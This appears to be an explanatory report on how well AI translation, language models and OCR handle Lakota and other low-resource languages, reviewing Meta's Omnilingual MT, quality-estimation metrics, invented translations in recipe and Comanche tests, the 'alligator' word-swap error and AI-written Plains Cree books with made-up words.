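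Robertson's paper appeared in the proceedings of a July 2026 workshop in San Diego on language technology for Indigenous languages. Papers were due on April 15 and final versions on May 22, according to AmericasNLP's *Sixth Workshop on NLP for Indigenous Languages of the Americas*, so the test cannot include any model released after that spring. Companies have since released stronger models, but there is no known published test of them on Lakota or Dakota.

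Newer models may well be better at Lakota. A model that reasons better might make better use of the grammar rules in a textbook. But the amount of Lakota text available for training has probably changed little, and Qian and Scherrer found that longer reasoning improved translation into poorly covered languages for only some models. An agency should not assume that a newer model has solved the problem until someone tests it with Lakota speakers.

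In the same proceedings, *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to write captions for pictures of Indigenous cultures. The captions were in Bribri, Guaraní, Yucatec Maya, Central Veracruz Nahuatl and Wixárika, none of which is related to Lakota. The organizers scored all 27 systems, entered by eight teams, automatically with chrF++, and people then judged the best ones for each language. The strongest systems wrote understandable captions that lacked detail and cultural knowledge, and the organizers called the task "largely unsolved".

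This result is better than the one for Lakota, but the tasks differ too much for a real comparison, because a caption can still be useful without every detail, while a voting notice needs the date.

### LakotaBERT and the hidden-word test

Parankusham and colleagues built LakotaBERT, which they call the first large language model for Lakota. Unlike the LLMs that people use for translation, it learns to fill gaps in a text rather than continue one. During training, the researchers hid 15% of the tokens in each passage, and the model guessed them from the words on both sides. In testing, it guessed 51% of the hidden tokens correctly, which they describe as comparable to English models.

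The scoring counts only the original token as correct. If the hidden word is "house" and the model guesses "home", the guess is marked wrong even if it fits the sentence. Some of the 49% of guesses marked wrong may therefore be reasonable.

But a model could do very well on this test and be unable to translate anything, because the test gives it no English sentence to translate. Guessing a missing word from its neighbors requires a sense of which words go together in Lakota. To translate "The polls close at eight", a system also has to work out which Lakota words express that meaning and write the whole sentence without surrounding Lakota text as a guide.

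The 51% is hard to interpret even as a measure of Lakota alone, because about 55% of the words in the test text were English. A hypothetical model that correctly guessed 65% of the English tokens and 34% of the Lakota ones would score about 51% overall. English made up even more of the whole collection, with about 5.6 million words against 2.9 million in Lakota.

The size of the collection is also unclear. The abstract gives 105,000 sentences, counting Lakota, English and parallel text together. With nearly 8.5 million words, the sentences would average about 80 words each, so either many of them are longer passages or the figure leaves out part of the text. The parallel text came to only about 700 lines. Meta's researchers class a language as extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000 documents, and 700 is less than 2% of that number.

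The quality of the text is another problem. Parankusham's team extracted most of it from PDF files with Tesseract, a free program that converts pictures of pages into text. They set accented characters aside at first and planned to restore them later. When Wright and colleagues ran Tesseract on Deloria's Lakota pages, it made about 54 errors for every 100 characters. It made 23 per 100 on a cleanly typeset Lakota page, though that page had only 142 characters. Parankusham's team used other material and filtered the output, so their text is probably better than that. But any remaining errors were also in the test text, so the model would have been scored as correct for reproducing Tesseract's misspellings.

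### Turning scanned pages into Lakota text

Some Lakota writing exists only on paper or as scanned images. The Minnesota project, for example, plans to convert scanned newspapers in Dakota and Lakota into searchable text. Until someone does this, language models and dictionary makers cannot easily use the newspapers.

Wright and colleagues tested whether small AI models could convert page images into text, a task called optical character recognition. They scanned 1,137 manuscript pages, but checking a transcription character by character is slow, so they transcribed only 30 of Deloria's pages by hand, along with 14 pages of learning materials. The 44 pages contain about 45,000 characters, a little over half of them in Lakota text.

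The researchers measured accuracy by the character error rate. This is the number of characters that someone would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to correct the output, divided by the number of characters in the correct text (N):

character error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Before any training on Lakota, the best open model, GLM-OCR, made about one error for every six characters (17.1%). It got fewer than 3% of the plain letters wrong but 85% of the accents and similar marks. These marks are part of the spelling, and some show whether a vowel is nasal. On Deloria's Lakota pages, the model made about 91 word errors for every 100 words.

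The team then trained the model in two ways. In direct training, the model learned from pictures of lines paired with the correct text. In the other method, the untrained model first wrote a draft, and a trained copy corrected that draft, also using the picture. They repeated the experiment ten times, each time training on about 35 pages and testing on about four others.

| Character error rate (%) | Lines marked by hand | Lines found by software | Whole page at once |
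|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-OCR, no Lakota training | 17.09 | 19.82 | 20.06 |
| GLM-OCR, direct training | 4.39 | 7.00 | 11.97 |
| GLM-OCR, draft and correction | 3.87 | 6.95 | 12.25 |

Transkribus, a commercial tool that people digitizing Lakota documents already use, had an error rate of 12.2% after training on the same pages.

The 3.9% in the first column depends on a person marking where each line of text begins and ends. When software found the lines, the error rate rose by 80% for the best method and by 59% for direct training, which the researchers recommend because it is simpler and almost as accurate. The software sometimes cut off accents at the edge of a line or missed handwritten notes. The models had trained only on lines marked by hand, so training them on the software's lines might recover some of the lost accuracy. Faded ink made little difference to the trained models on Lakota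 text.

The 3.9% average also includes English, which the models read well from the start. On Deloria's Lakota pages, the trained models still had error rates of 6% to 7%, even when a person had marked the lines. A line there has about 69 characters, so a proofreader would have to correct four or five of them. That is much less work than typing the page, but the researchers did not measure the time saved.

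### How far a few checked pages go

The models needed little training text. A single transcribed page improved the draft-and-correction method, four pages brought its error rate below 10%, and nine pages brought it to within about one percentage point of the result for the full set. Each figure is an average over 100 training runs with different pages, so a lucky choice of pages is unlikely to explain the results.

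The model could already read the plain letters, so it mainly had to learn the accents, and it was given a picture of the page. Methods that corrected the draft without the picture needed 18 pages before they did better than no training. Direct training on one page also made the model insert more text that was not on the page, which the researchers suspect it invented.

A directly trained model that learned from both Deloria's spelling and the Colorado system read Lakota text about as accurately as models trained on only one of them. Its error rate was 5.44% on Deloria's pages, against 5.39% for the model trained only on that spelling, and 3.48% on the Colorado pages, against 3.75%. This result is unlikely to hold for translation, because a translation system has to choose one spelling system and use it consistently, while a program that reads a page only has to copy the spelling it finds.

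Translation would also need far more text, because the system has to produce the Lakota words itself. The 44 pages probably have about 8,000 words, many of them English, while the Weather Service wants at least 60,000 words to start on a new language.

Deloria's manuscripts could still be valuable for translation. They include both word-by-word and natural English translations next to the Lakota, so each transcribed page could also provide parallel text. But the texts are traditional stories, and training data drawn mainly from them would contain few of the words that an aid form needs. The nonsense that FEMA distributed in Alaska came from a similar collection.

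The large commercial models may never train on these transcriptions, because Wright and colleagues are keeping them private, in line with the CARE principles for Indigenous data. The wider archive is for tribal use only. They chose models small enough to run on an ordinary computer so that community members would not have to send documents to a company.

They also left translation out of the project on purpose. Community members working on Lakota education and revitalization told them that transcription was the bottleneck, and learners get useful practice from translating by hand.

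## Meta's translator for 1,600 languages and how its output is scored

On March 17, 2026, Meta, the company that owns Facebook, introduced Omnilingual Machine Translation, a family of systems for more than 1,600 languages, according to *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation* (2026), an article from the translation-industry news site Slator. That was the widest coverage of any tested system at the time. Meta's earlier system, No Language Left Behind (NLLB-200), covered about 200 languages. At the launch, Meta released test data but not the translation models, so a public body could not install one.

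### What the system learned from

For many of these languages, the Bible is the only parallel text. Its numbered verses make it easy to match each sentence with its translation, and Alastruey and colleagues used it for about 1,600 languages. They think a system can probably learn to read a language from such text, but they warn that a system that learns to write the language from it will produce "very unnatural style and various translation errors".

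The team also collected web pages and PDFs in more than 2,000 languages. Most of this text has no translation, so they made one by machine, a method called back-translation. A model translates a sentence from the small language into English, and the system then trains on the pair in reverse, with the machine's English as the source and the human sentence as the target. The English may be clumsy, but the system is trained to produce sentences that a person wrote. In a trial with a smaller model, this raised the average chrF++ score for translating English into the least-covered languages from 20.0 to 24.3.

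The team made some of the synthetic text by machine-translating English educational texts into the small languages. They removed pairs whose meanings did not seem to match, but their filter relied partly on another model and may have missed errors in the languages it handles worst.

Meta also commissioned a collection of new sentences called MeDLEy. Linguists wrote 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences, to cover 61 grammatical features, such as how a language shows who causes an action. Professional translators then translated them into 109 low-resource languages, working from whichever of eight major languages suited them. The collection has about three times as many sentences as LakotaBERT had lines of parallel text, but none of the 109 languages is Indigenous to the United States or Canada.

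To test the new sentences, the team trained two existing systems on them and evaluated both on five African languages. A general Llama model, which had almost no ability in these languages, rose from 8.5 to 22.3 on chrF++ when translating out of English. NLLB-200, which already covered all five, gained about four points translating into English but fell from 31.8 to 30.6 translating out of English. A few thousand good sentences can therefore give a system a start in a new language, but they did not improve the more capable system's translations out of English.

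The team also changed how the system splits words. They doubled its vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and chose the new ones from text in all the languages. An average sentence then took 45 tokens instead of 81. In a trial with a small model, the average score for translation out of English rose from 17.8 to 22.5. The larger vocabulary should help languages with long words, although the new tokens still follow frequent letter patterns.

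### Two designs and a search for similar sentences

Meta built two kinds of system from its LLM, Llama 3. The first, OMT-LLaMA, translates by continuing a request one token at a time, as other LLMs do. Its largest version has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can write in more than 1,000 languages.

The second, OMT-NLLB, has 3 billion parameters and two separate parts: an encoder that converts the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder that writes the translation from them. The encoder is pretrained to give sentences with the same meaning nearly the same numbers, whatever their language.

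These shared numbers make it possible to train the decoder without parallel text. The encoder converts a sentence in a small language into numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the sentence from them. Translation improved for 105 of the 114 languages trained this way, and the average gain was 5.2 chrF++ points. OMT-NLLB can translate from 1,600 languages but into only about 250. A public body would need OMT-LLaMA to send an official message in most endangered languages.

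OMT-LLaMA can also use existing translations when it translates. For a sentence such as "Your polling place has moved to the school", a search program splits the sentence into phrases and searches a database for sentences that share its words or resemble its meaning. It then adds as many as 80 of these, with their translations, to the request. If one of them contains "polling place", the model can copy the wording of its translation.

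This retrieval helped least where data was scarce. In a test on 56 language pairs, it raised the score for single sentences by 2.3 chrF++ points where the database had at least 30,000 examples, and by only 0.5 where it had fewer. Results were more encouraging in a separate trial on 20 difficult languages, where a simpler form of retrieval raised the score for translation out of English from 24.1 to 26.8. Further training on the same examples instead raised it to 28.9, and combining the two raised it to 29.3. Each of those languages had at least 11,000 translated words, sentences or paragraphs.

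An ordinary Llama model with both kinds of help scored 20.1, lower than OMT-LLaMA with neither. A public body could put its own approved translations into such a database without retraining the model. The team did not test this with official notices.

### How people rated the translations

Automatic scores give little indication of whether a reader would get the right message, so Meta also paid people to compare translations with their sources and rate them from 1 to 5. The guidelines illustrate the scale with examples in English and Spanish, and the table translates the Spanish into English.

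| Rating | What it means | Example from the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little in common | "Open museums" became "Open malls" |
| 2 | Important information changed or missing | "Flight to London" became "Flight from London" |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with minor details lost | "Table for 3 adults" became "Table for 3" |
| 4 | Close paraphrase | "Bird" became "birdie" |
| 5 | Same meaning and tone | "Hi friends" became "Hello guys" |

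A translation with a wrong number also gets a 2, so a voting notice with the wrong closing time would too. Three people rated each sentence, and its score was the median of their ratings. They read each sentence within its paragraph, so they could mark down a translation that clashed with the sentences around it.

For a whole paragraph, the team used the harmonic mean, which gives low ratings more weight than an ordinary average does. If a notice has four sentences rated 5, 5, 5 and 2, the result is

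4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/2) = 3.6

compared with an ordinary average of 4.25. Even the stricter figure looks respectable, although the one bad sentence may be the one with the closing time.

The test sentences came from BOUQuET, a collection that linguists wrote from scratch in eight languages other than English. It covers everyday kinds of text, such as conversations, instructions and social media posts, and exists in 275 language varieties. Because the sentences are new, a model is less likely to have seen them in training than Bible verses. The collected ratings, known as Met-BOUQuET, cover 161 translation directions. (English to Plains Cree is one direction, and Plains Cree to English is another.)

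In the second round, people rated OMT-LLaMA, sometimes with retrieval, against the strongest rival in each of 57 translation directions. In a few cases Meta's entry was an ordinary Llama model with Meta's retrieval. The table gives average ratings. A "larger" language is one with at least a million parallel documents.

| Direction | Meta's system | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Larger to larger | 4.03 | 3.45 |
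| Larger to smaller | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Smaller to larger | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Smaller to smaller | 2.96 | 2.66 |

The rivals' ratings are good evidence of what Meta calls the generation bottleneck, a system's tendency to interpret a small language better than it writes it. The rivals averaged 2.69 when translating from the smaller languages but only 1.61 when translating into them. Meta's system closed most of that gap, although the two rows do not cover the same language pairs in opposite directions. In a separate test with automatic scores, output quality depended on which language the system had to write, and changing the source from English to another large language made little difference.

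About 30% of ratings in the second round were very low and about 30% were very high, so an average of 2.99 does not mean that most sentences were mostly right. The average also excludes some of the worst cases, because the team dropped any direction in which more than 80% of the first batch received the lowest rating. Only one of the 57 directions had English on either side, so this round provides almost no direct evidence about English notices.

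### What "understands" and "non-trivial" mean

Meta's main result is that the number of languages its systems "understand sufficiently well" rose from about 200 to over 400. A language counts if the systems' translations from it into English average above 2.5 on the five-point scale, which Alastruey and colleagues say roughly means conveying the core meaning of most sentences.

The systems translated the Gospel of John from 1,560 languages into English, and a program called MetricX scored the results against an English Bible. No one rated these translations by hand. The team converted the MetricX scores to the five-point scale using a curve fitted to human ratings of other translations into English. By this estimate, OMT-LLaMA scored above 2.5 for 440 languages, OMT-NLLB for 416 and the older NLLB-200 for 221.

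At a stricter threshold of 3.5, which the team labels "good", all three systems passed for about 130 languages. The whole increase is therefore between 2.5 and 3.5, where a reader of English could often get the gist of a letter but should not rely on the details. Testing on the Bible may also inflate the scores, because some systems may have seen the test text in training and about 30% of the verses in John closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible.

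The reverse test, translating the same text from English into the 1,560 languages, is more relevant to official messages. When the team ranked the languages by score, the other systems' output fell to a "near-random" level after 300 to 400 languages, while Meta's stayed above it for about 1,200. "Non-trivial" means only that the output resembles the human translation more than near-random text does, and the paper sets no exact cutoff.

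This is a very low standard for an official message. A text in the right language will share some common words and endings with almost any reference translation, so it can beat near-random output and still give the wrong instruction. The researchers say that none of their automatic scores can measure whether the writing in these languages is grammatical or natural, and that they cannot tell how many languages have good enough translations.

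Meta's system had an advantage in this test because it had trained on other books of the Bible in the same languages and had been exposed to their style. Some competing systems could not accept requests for languages they didn't support, so the team asked them for a related or neighboring language instead, which was bound to make their output differ from the target. The team also concedes that better instructions might have helped the competing systems.

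Meta compared its translator only with models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma 3, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which it set to do little reasoning. Meta did not test the strongest commercial models of early 2026, and companies have since released better ones. The results show that a small specialized system can beat much larger general ones, but not that it beats the best chatbot an official could use today.

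The BOUQuET sentences give a better idea of performance on ordinary text. The table shows average chrF++ scores for the 8-billion-parameter OMT-LLaMA, grouped by how much parallel text each language has.

| Parallel documents | Into English | From English | From English, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 65.1 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| 1 million to 50 million | 53.5 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 38.7 | 30.8 | 26.0 |
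| 1,000 to 40,000 | 27.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Under 1,000 | 21.6 | 12.6 | 14.3 |

Meta's clearest gain when writing is in the middle row. In the bottom row, three rival systems scored higher than OMT-LLaMA, though the differences at that level probably mean little. The LakotaBERT collection would be in that row. Only the top two groups pass Bansal and colleagues' threshold of 45, and the second barely does.

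### Which North American languages the tests include

The only Indigenous languages from north of Mexico in BOUQuET are Cherokee, Plains Cree and Greenlandic. Plains Cree appears twice, in syllabic characters and in the Latin alphabet. Lakota, Navajo, Inuktitut and Yup'ik are missing. Some of them may be among the 1,560 languages in the Bible test, since Navajo and Inuktitut both have complete Bibles, but the paper does not list the test's languages.

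It also gives no table of the finished systems' scores for individual languages. Raters judged translations involving Plains Cree and Greenlandic, but not Cherokee. Alastruey and colleagues say that the English to Plains Cree set has "very few good translations". That set mixed the output of many systems, including early versions of Meta's, so it does not show how well the finished system translates into Plains Cree. But the shortage is still a bad sign, because the team had tried to include both good and bad translations.

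The tests include many more languages of Mexico and Central America, and the results for them are uneven. Meta's system made one of its largest improvements over a rival when translating from Spanish into Alacatlatzala Mixtec. From Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language, both systems mostly received the lowest rating, even though Tzotzil is one of the 109 languages in MeDLEy. A list of the languages a system "supports" would not show this difference.

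### Scoring a translation without a reference

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is using only the source text and the translation, so a public body could in principle use it on a new notice. Meta's quality estimation tool is BLASER 3.

BLASER 3 uses an encoder of the same family as the one in OMT-NLLB. It converts the source into a list of 1,024 numbers, s, and the translation into another, t. The tool then joins four lists:

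[ s ; t ; |s − t| ; s × t ]

The third list contains the differences between s and t at each position, and the fourth contains the products. With two positions instead of 1,024, a source of (0.9, 0.2) and a translation of (0.8, −0.5) would give differences of 0.1 and 0.7 and products of 0.72 and −0.10. A small neural network, which learns from human ratings which differences matter, turns the combined 4,096 numbers into a score from 0 to 1.

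The team had about 1.6 million examples with human ratings, but these cover a limited range of languages. To get more examples, they took two million sentences that already had human translations and ran them through five translation systems. Another program, MetricX, scored each result against the human translation, which the team then removed from the training example. BLASER 3 learned from these examples to predict MetricX's scores without seeing a human translation.

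To check the tool, the researchers measured how closely its ranking of translations matched the raters' ranking. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n translations without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a translation's two ranks. Suppose people rank five translations from first to fifth, and a program ranks the same five third, second, first, fifth and fourth. The squared differences are 4, 0, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The program has put the best translation third and the third-best first.

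| Quality estimation tool | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| BLASER 2 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| BLASER 3 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

BLASER 3 is clearly the best of the four for translations into English. For translations out of English, it is no better than MetricX-24, and its 0.46 is slightly worse than the figure in the example with five translations.

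The paper claims that BLASER 3 covers more than 1,600 languages "in the source-side", meaning the language a translation starts from. Official messages start in English, so the endangered language is the one being translated into. The researchers suspect that the encoder copes well with unfamiliar source languages because the source sentences are properly written, whereas errors in translations make it harder for the encoder to apply what it learned from other languages. The wide coverage would therefore help an agency check an English translation of a letter written in Plains Cree, but it isn't evidence that BLASER 3 can check a notice translated into Plains Cree.

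English to Plains Cree was among the directions where automatic scores agreed least with people's ratings. This does not prove that the scores were useless there, because if nearly every translation is bad, there is little difference in quality for a program to rank. But an official could not use even a high correlation to decide what score makes a notice safe to send, because a correlation only compares rankings.

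Automatic scores also often fail to reflect that a translation is in the wrong language. The team corrected for this by multiplying the quality score by the probability that the text is in the requested language, as estimated by the language identification program GlotLID. A translation with a score of 0.8 and an estimated 5% chance of being in the right language would get 0.04. For translation from larger into smaller languages, this raised the best correlation achieved without a reference translation from 0.32 to 0.47.

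A check like this might have caught the brochure that FEMA published in Inuktitut characters for Iñupiaq speakers. It would be less dependable for closely related languages such as Central and Siberian Yupik. GlotLID also tends to assign lower confidence scores to text in low-resource languages, even when the text is good, so multiplying by those scores can mark down correct translations.

Automatic scores can also be too generous when a single key word is wrong, even in large languages. Staff found this when they examined translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian, languages they could read. In one Swedish sentence about cucumbers, the translation had tomatoes. The guidelines would give this a 2, but the scoring programs did not penalize it as heavily. In an official message, the wrong word could be the name of a street or a day of the week. Only someone who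 reads the endangered language could check its translations in the same way.

### How much quality varies between languages

Meta's averages hide large differences between languages. These are easier to see in *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 LLMs on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages paired with English. *Nsanku* scored the models by averaging BLEU and a form of chrF. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 26.9, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 24.9 and GPT-4.1 at 23.2. The test ended in January 2026, and the commercial models it included are now old.

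Averaged over all 19 models, scores ranged from 11.7 for Nkonya to 25.7 for Siwu. Twi is much more widely spoken and more studied than Siwu, yet it came fifth, behind four languages with fewer speakers. Moore and colleagues suggest that differences in the quality of the Bible translations affected the scores. They also warn that some models may have been trained on the verses. If so, a model could score well on Siwu verses by reproducing the Siwu Bible and still fail to translate a health notice into Siwu.

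The researchers also measured how much each model's score varied from language to language. The five models with the best averages varied widely, and the steadier models had mediocre scores across languages. A public body therefore could not assume that a model with a high average would work for a particular language.

The weakest model, a small one from the French company Mistral, had a chrF of 19.9 but a BLEU of only 4.2. Its output shared a fair number of letter sequences with the human translations but almost no whole phrases. This is another reason to doubt that OMT-LLaMA's score of 18.8 for languages with 1,000 to 40,000 parallel documents means its output is usable, although the two tests used different languages and sentences.

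*Nsanku* has flaws that make its exact figures unreliable. It never states clearly whether the models translated into or out of English. File names such as "twi-eng" suggest into English, but the discussion of Ghanaian word structure suggests the opposite. If the models translated out of English, some of the difference in scores between languages comes from the metric, because chrF scores depend partly on how a language forms its words. The paper gives both 300 and 200 as the number of sentences per language. It reports a median model score of about 13.7, but the middle model in its own ranking scored 16.0.

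One chart also differs from the main table. It puts Twi first with 62%, using an "accuracy" percentage that the paper does not define. The order of the languages near the top is therefore uncertain, but the chart and the table both put Nkonya last, with less than half the score of the leading language.

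## Invented translations: tests in India and on Comanche, and AI-written language books

Average scores like those in *Nsanku* show how often systems fail, but not what readers see when they do, which is sometimes an invented translation. Tests on Indian recipes and on Comanche produced examples, and others have been on sale in AI-written language textbooks.

### Recipes that the models made up

In *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) describe how speakers of ten languages of eastern India recorded 1,060 traditional recipes. The contributors, 368 women and 26 men, photographed each step on a phone and explained it in their own language. A local coordinator, also a native speaker, checked every recipe, and Karya, the Indian organization behind the project, paid $8.68 for each. People wrote the recipes from their own cooking, so the recipes are unlikely to be in a model's training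 data.

The languages are all on a UNESCO list of endangered languages, but they vary greatly in size. Sadri has about five million speakers and Ho about one million, while Kaman Mishmi is critically endangered and is spoken in remote border areas.

The researchers had six models translate recipes into English: three commercial ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) and three that anyone can download (Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.1 and Aya Expanse 8B). All six date from 2025 or earlier. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, compared each result with a human translation and rated it from 1 to 5 for meaning, fluency, comprehensibility and cultural fit. People checked some of the ratings, particularly where these two models disagreed.

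Most models failed almost completely on Kaman Mishmi, Bodo, Ho, Santhali and Mundari. For Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, they wrote entirely different recipes, replacing silkworm dishes with mushroom or chicken ones. Their English was still good, and fluency was rated higher than meaning across nearly all models and languages. Joshi and colleagues therefore call the models "fluent fabricators".

One example is a recipe for drumstick, a long green seed pod. In the human translation, the cook fries the pods with onion, chilies, turmeric, salt and tomatoes, and the dish is ready in about ten minutes. The machine produced a numbered recipe for "Sujani (Vegetable Curry)" that lists soap nuts for washing, has the cook boil something for an hour, and includes the step "Wait for the elderly to wake up". A note at the end suggests that "sujani" is a local term for certain greens in Ho cooking. The turmeric,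 chilies, salt and rice match the original, but they would match most curries in the region. With its tidy layout and explanatory note, the recipe looks more reliable than a garbled sentence would.

Some errors probably came from larger neighboring languages. The models consistently translated *jhingi*, a kind of gourd, as prawns or shrimp, and the Hindi word for prawn is *jhinga*.

The models also translated the recipes with the help of background on the language and its speakers, a few sample translations, and advice on keeping local terms. Every model improved. Mistral's ratings rose from 1.0, the lowest possible, to 4.0 or more, and Gemini's ratings for fluency and comprehensibility in Santhali were nearly perfect. The near-total failures therefore seem to have occurred mainly when the models had no help.

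Without help, Gemini changed a star fruit and fish curry into a dish of bamboo shoot and fish, left out the mortar and pestle, and added a gas stove. With help, it got the star fruit and the mortar and pestle right but still included a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

It is hard to tell how much the models learned from the help. Only three recipes per language had human translations, so the test covers 30 recipes. The help also included general information about what such recipes contain, which can help a model guess better without understanding more of the text. The instructions asked for a confidence level with each translation, which could warn a reader. But all six sample translations in the printed instructions were labelled "High", so a model that followed them would tend to write "High" too. Joshi and colleagues do not report whether the confidence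 levels matched the quality of the translations.

An English speaker might wonder about the soap nuts, but an official who doesn't know Ho could send out an equally strange sentence in that language without noticing.

### What letter overlap hides in Comanche

Comanche, a language of the southern Great Plains, has fewer than 50 fluent speakers. For *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), Alvarez, Karajeanes and colleagues gathered 412 Comanche phrases from dictionaries, videos and other public sources, then tried to generate more with GPT-4o. They gave the model 80 English sentences with their Comanche translations and asked it to translate 20 others. They kept an output if it was at least 10% similar to the real Comanche sentence.

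Their measure was normalized Levenshtein similarity. In its usual form, it counts the same kind of corrections as the character error rate in the Lakota scanning tests (d), but divides them by the length of the longer sentence (L):

similarity = 1 − d / L

The paper prints five of GPT-4o's sentences next to the real ones, with these scores:

| English sentence | Similarity to the real Comanche |
|---|---|
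| I see a bird | 72% |
| Everyday speak Comanche | 69% |
| I don't understand you | 64% |
| We dance for our People | 36% |
| I lost my money that I had put in a can | 31% |

Even the top three scores don't show whether a Comanche speaker would understand the sentences. In "I see a bird", GPT-4o's version differs from the real one only at the end of one word. This could be a spelling variant or a grammatical error, and Alvarez and colleagues do not say which. In English, "The road is open" and "The road is closed" have opposite meanings, but changing the first into the second takes only four edits. The second sentence has 18 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 4/18, or 78%, which is higher than any score in the table.

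The lowest score, 31%, is no better than the score for two unrelated sentences, "I see a bird" and "We are closed". GPT-4o's sentence about the lost money ends in *puni*, which is also the last word of "I see a bird" in Comanche and apparently means "see". The English sentence doesn't mention seeing and the real translation doesn't contain *puni*, so GPT-4o probably took the word from the sample sentences.

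All five sentences easily pass the 10% threshold. Alvarez and colleagues call that threshold a starting point and plan to raise it. They interviewed a man of Comanche and Rarámuri heritage who had not learned either language, but they do not report that any Comanche speaker read the generated sentences.

GPT-4o would have been a poor substitute for a speaker. Without examples, it identified only 56 of the 412 real phrases as Comanche. With three examples, it told Comanche from English every time, but telling real Comanche from an imitation is much harder.

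### The alligator problem

An invented translation can also be wrong in only one or two words. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) describes a common error in Google's translation systems for low-resource languages, the "alligator problem", in which the system swaps a word for another of the same kind. The Meiteilon sentence for "I believe a lion is stronger than a tiger", from India, came out as "I believe a snake is stronger than a crocodile". A Twi sentence about wanting to be a dog for a day became one about being a crocodile.

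The systems had learned these languages from separate texts in each language, without human translations. A program can work out from such text that a word names an animal, because it appears among the same words as other animal names. But lions and crocodiles appear in similar sentences, so the text gives little evidence of which word means "lion". Weekdays, months, colors and numbers cause the same difficulty. Nielsen and colleagues also found the error in LLM translations.

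Official messages depend heavily on weekdays, dates and numbers. In one test sentence translated from Udmurt, a language of Russia, "from Mondays to Saturdays" became "Monday through Friday". The English is grammatical and the schedule is plausible, so a reader without the original has no reason to doubt it. A speaker who received a voting notice with the wrong weekday would have no reason to doubt it either.

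Round-trip translation may also miss the error. If a system always translates English "lion" as the word for "crocodile", it may well translate that word back as "lion".

### Correcting swapped words with a word list

To measure the problem in 122 languages, the researchers looked for certain animals, colors, weekdays, months and numbers in human translations into English. They then checked whether the machine's English had the same word, a different word from the same group, or neither.

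Their repair used a list of about 4,000 English words and short phrases that people had translated into each language. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the source sentence, the first system's draft and the whole list, and asked it to correct the draft.

| Translation into English | Right word | Swapped word | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 languages, draft | 59.4% | 3.8% | 52.4 |
| All 122 languages, corrected | 62.4% | 2.8% | 53.2 |
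| Worst-affected fifth, draft | 49.6% | 8.3% | 45.3 |
| Worst-affected fifth, corrected | 57.0% | 4.8% | 46.3 |

The correction removed about a quarter of the swaps overall and about 40% in the worst-affected languages, where nearly one in twenty words was still swapped afterward. The chrF score rose by only about one point in both groups, so anyone relying on chrF alone would hardly have noticed the correction or the original problem.

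In more than a third of cases, the output had neither the right word nor another from its group. Some of these outputs are harmless, such as "a dozen" for "twelve", and others are real errors, so the full error rate is unknown. When Gemini translated on its own with the same word list, it reportedly produced the right word only 2.9% of the time, yet its chrF was just four points below the first system's. A scoring fault seems more likely than a real failure of that size.

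Giving Gemini only the entries that matched words in the sentence worked less well than giving it the whole list. Words in running text often differ from their dictionary forms. The Udmurt word for April is *oshtolez'*, but in the phrase "in April 2020" it becomes *oshtoleze*, so a simple search would not find it. When the correction recovered the right word, the dictionary form appeared in the source only 56% of the time. Searching would probably work even worse for a polysynthetic language, in which each word has many more forms.

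Official messages need translation out of English. In that direction, the researchers could not count swapped words because of these changing forms, so they report only chrF, which rose from 43.5 to 44.0. That score doesn't show whether the word list corrected many wrong weekdays or very few. A public body can avoid part of the risk by writing dates and times in numerals.

### Language books with invented words

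In the autumn of 2024, language teachers in Canada found a series of suspicious books on Amazon that had nearly identical covers and cost $45 to $65 Canadian. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book* describes one of them, *The Most Frequently Used Plains Cree Adjectives*, by a "Thomas Bear". APTN could find no trace of an expert by that name, and a search for the book's ISBN found nothing.

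Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor from Ministikwan Lake Cree Nation, read a sample for APTN and found that most of the words were mistranslated or made up. For example, the book translated *nikan* as "all", but it means "in the front". Lewis also pointed out that Cree does not fully have adjectives, so even the book's subject came from English grammar.

The most detailed check is by a linguist at the University of Alberta. Arppe, in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, went through the first eight verbs and seven nouns in the series' Plains Cree material and found eight of the 15 entirely wrong. These are some of the entries:

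| Cree entry | Meaning in the book | Meaning according to Arppe |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |
| *niteh* | want | my heart |
| *nâpêw* | man | man |
| *pimâtisiwin* | life | life |

The other seven were correct or close. This makes the book more deceptive, because a beginner who looked up "man" and "life" elsewhere would find both correct.

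The example sentences contained real Cree words but mostly did not follow Cree grammar. They used a separate pronoun for "I", as English does, whereas Cree marks the person in the verb. The English was also faulty in places. For example, the sentence for "life" repeats "if you embrace it" three times.

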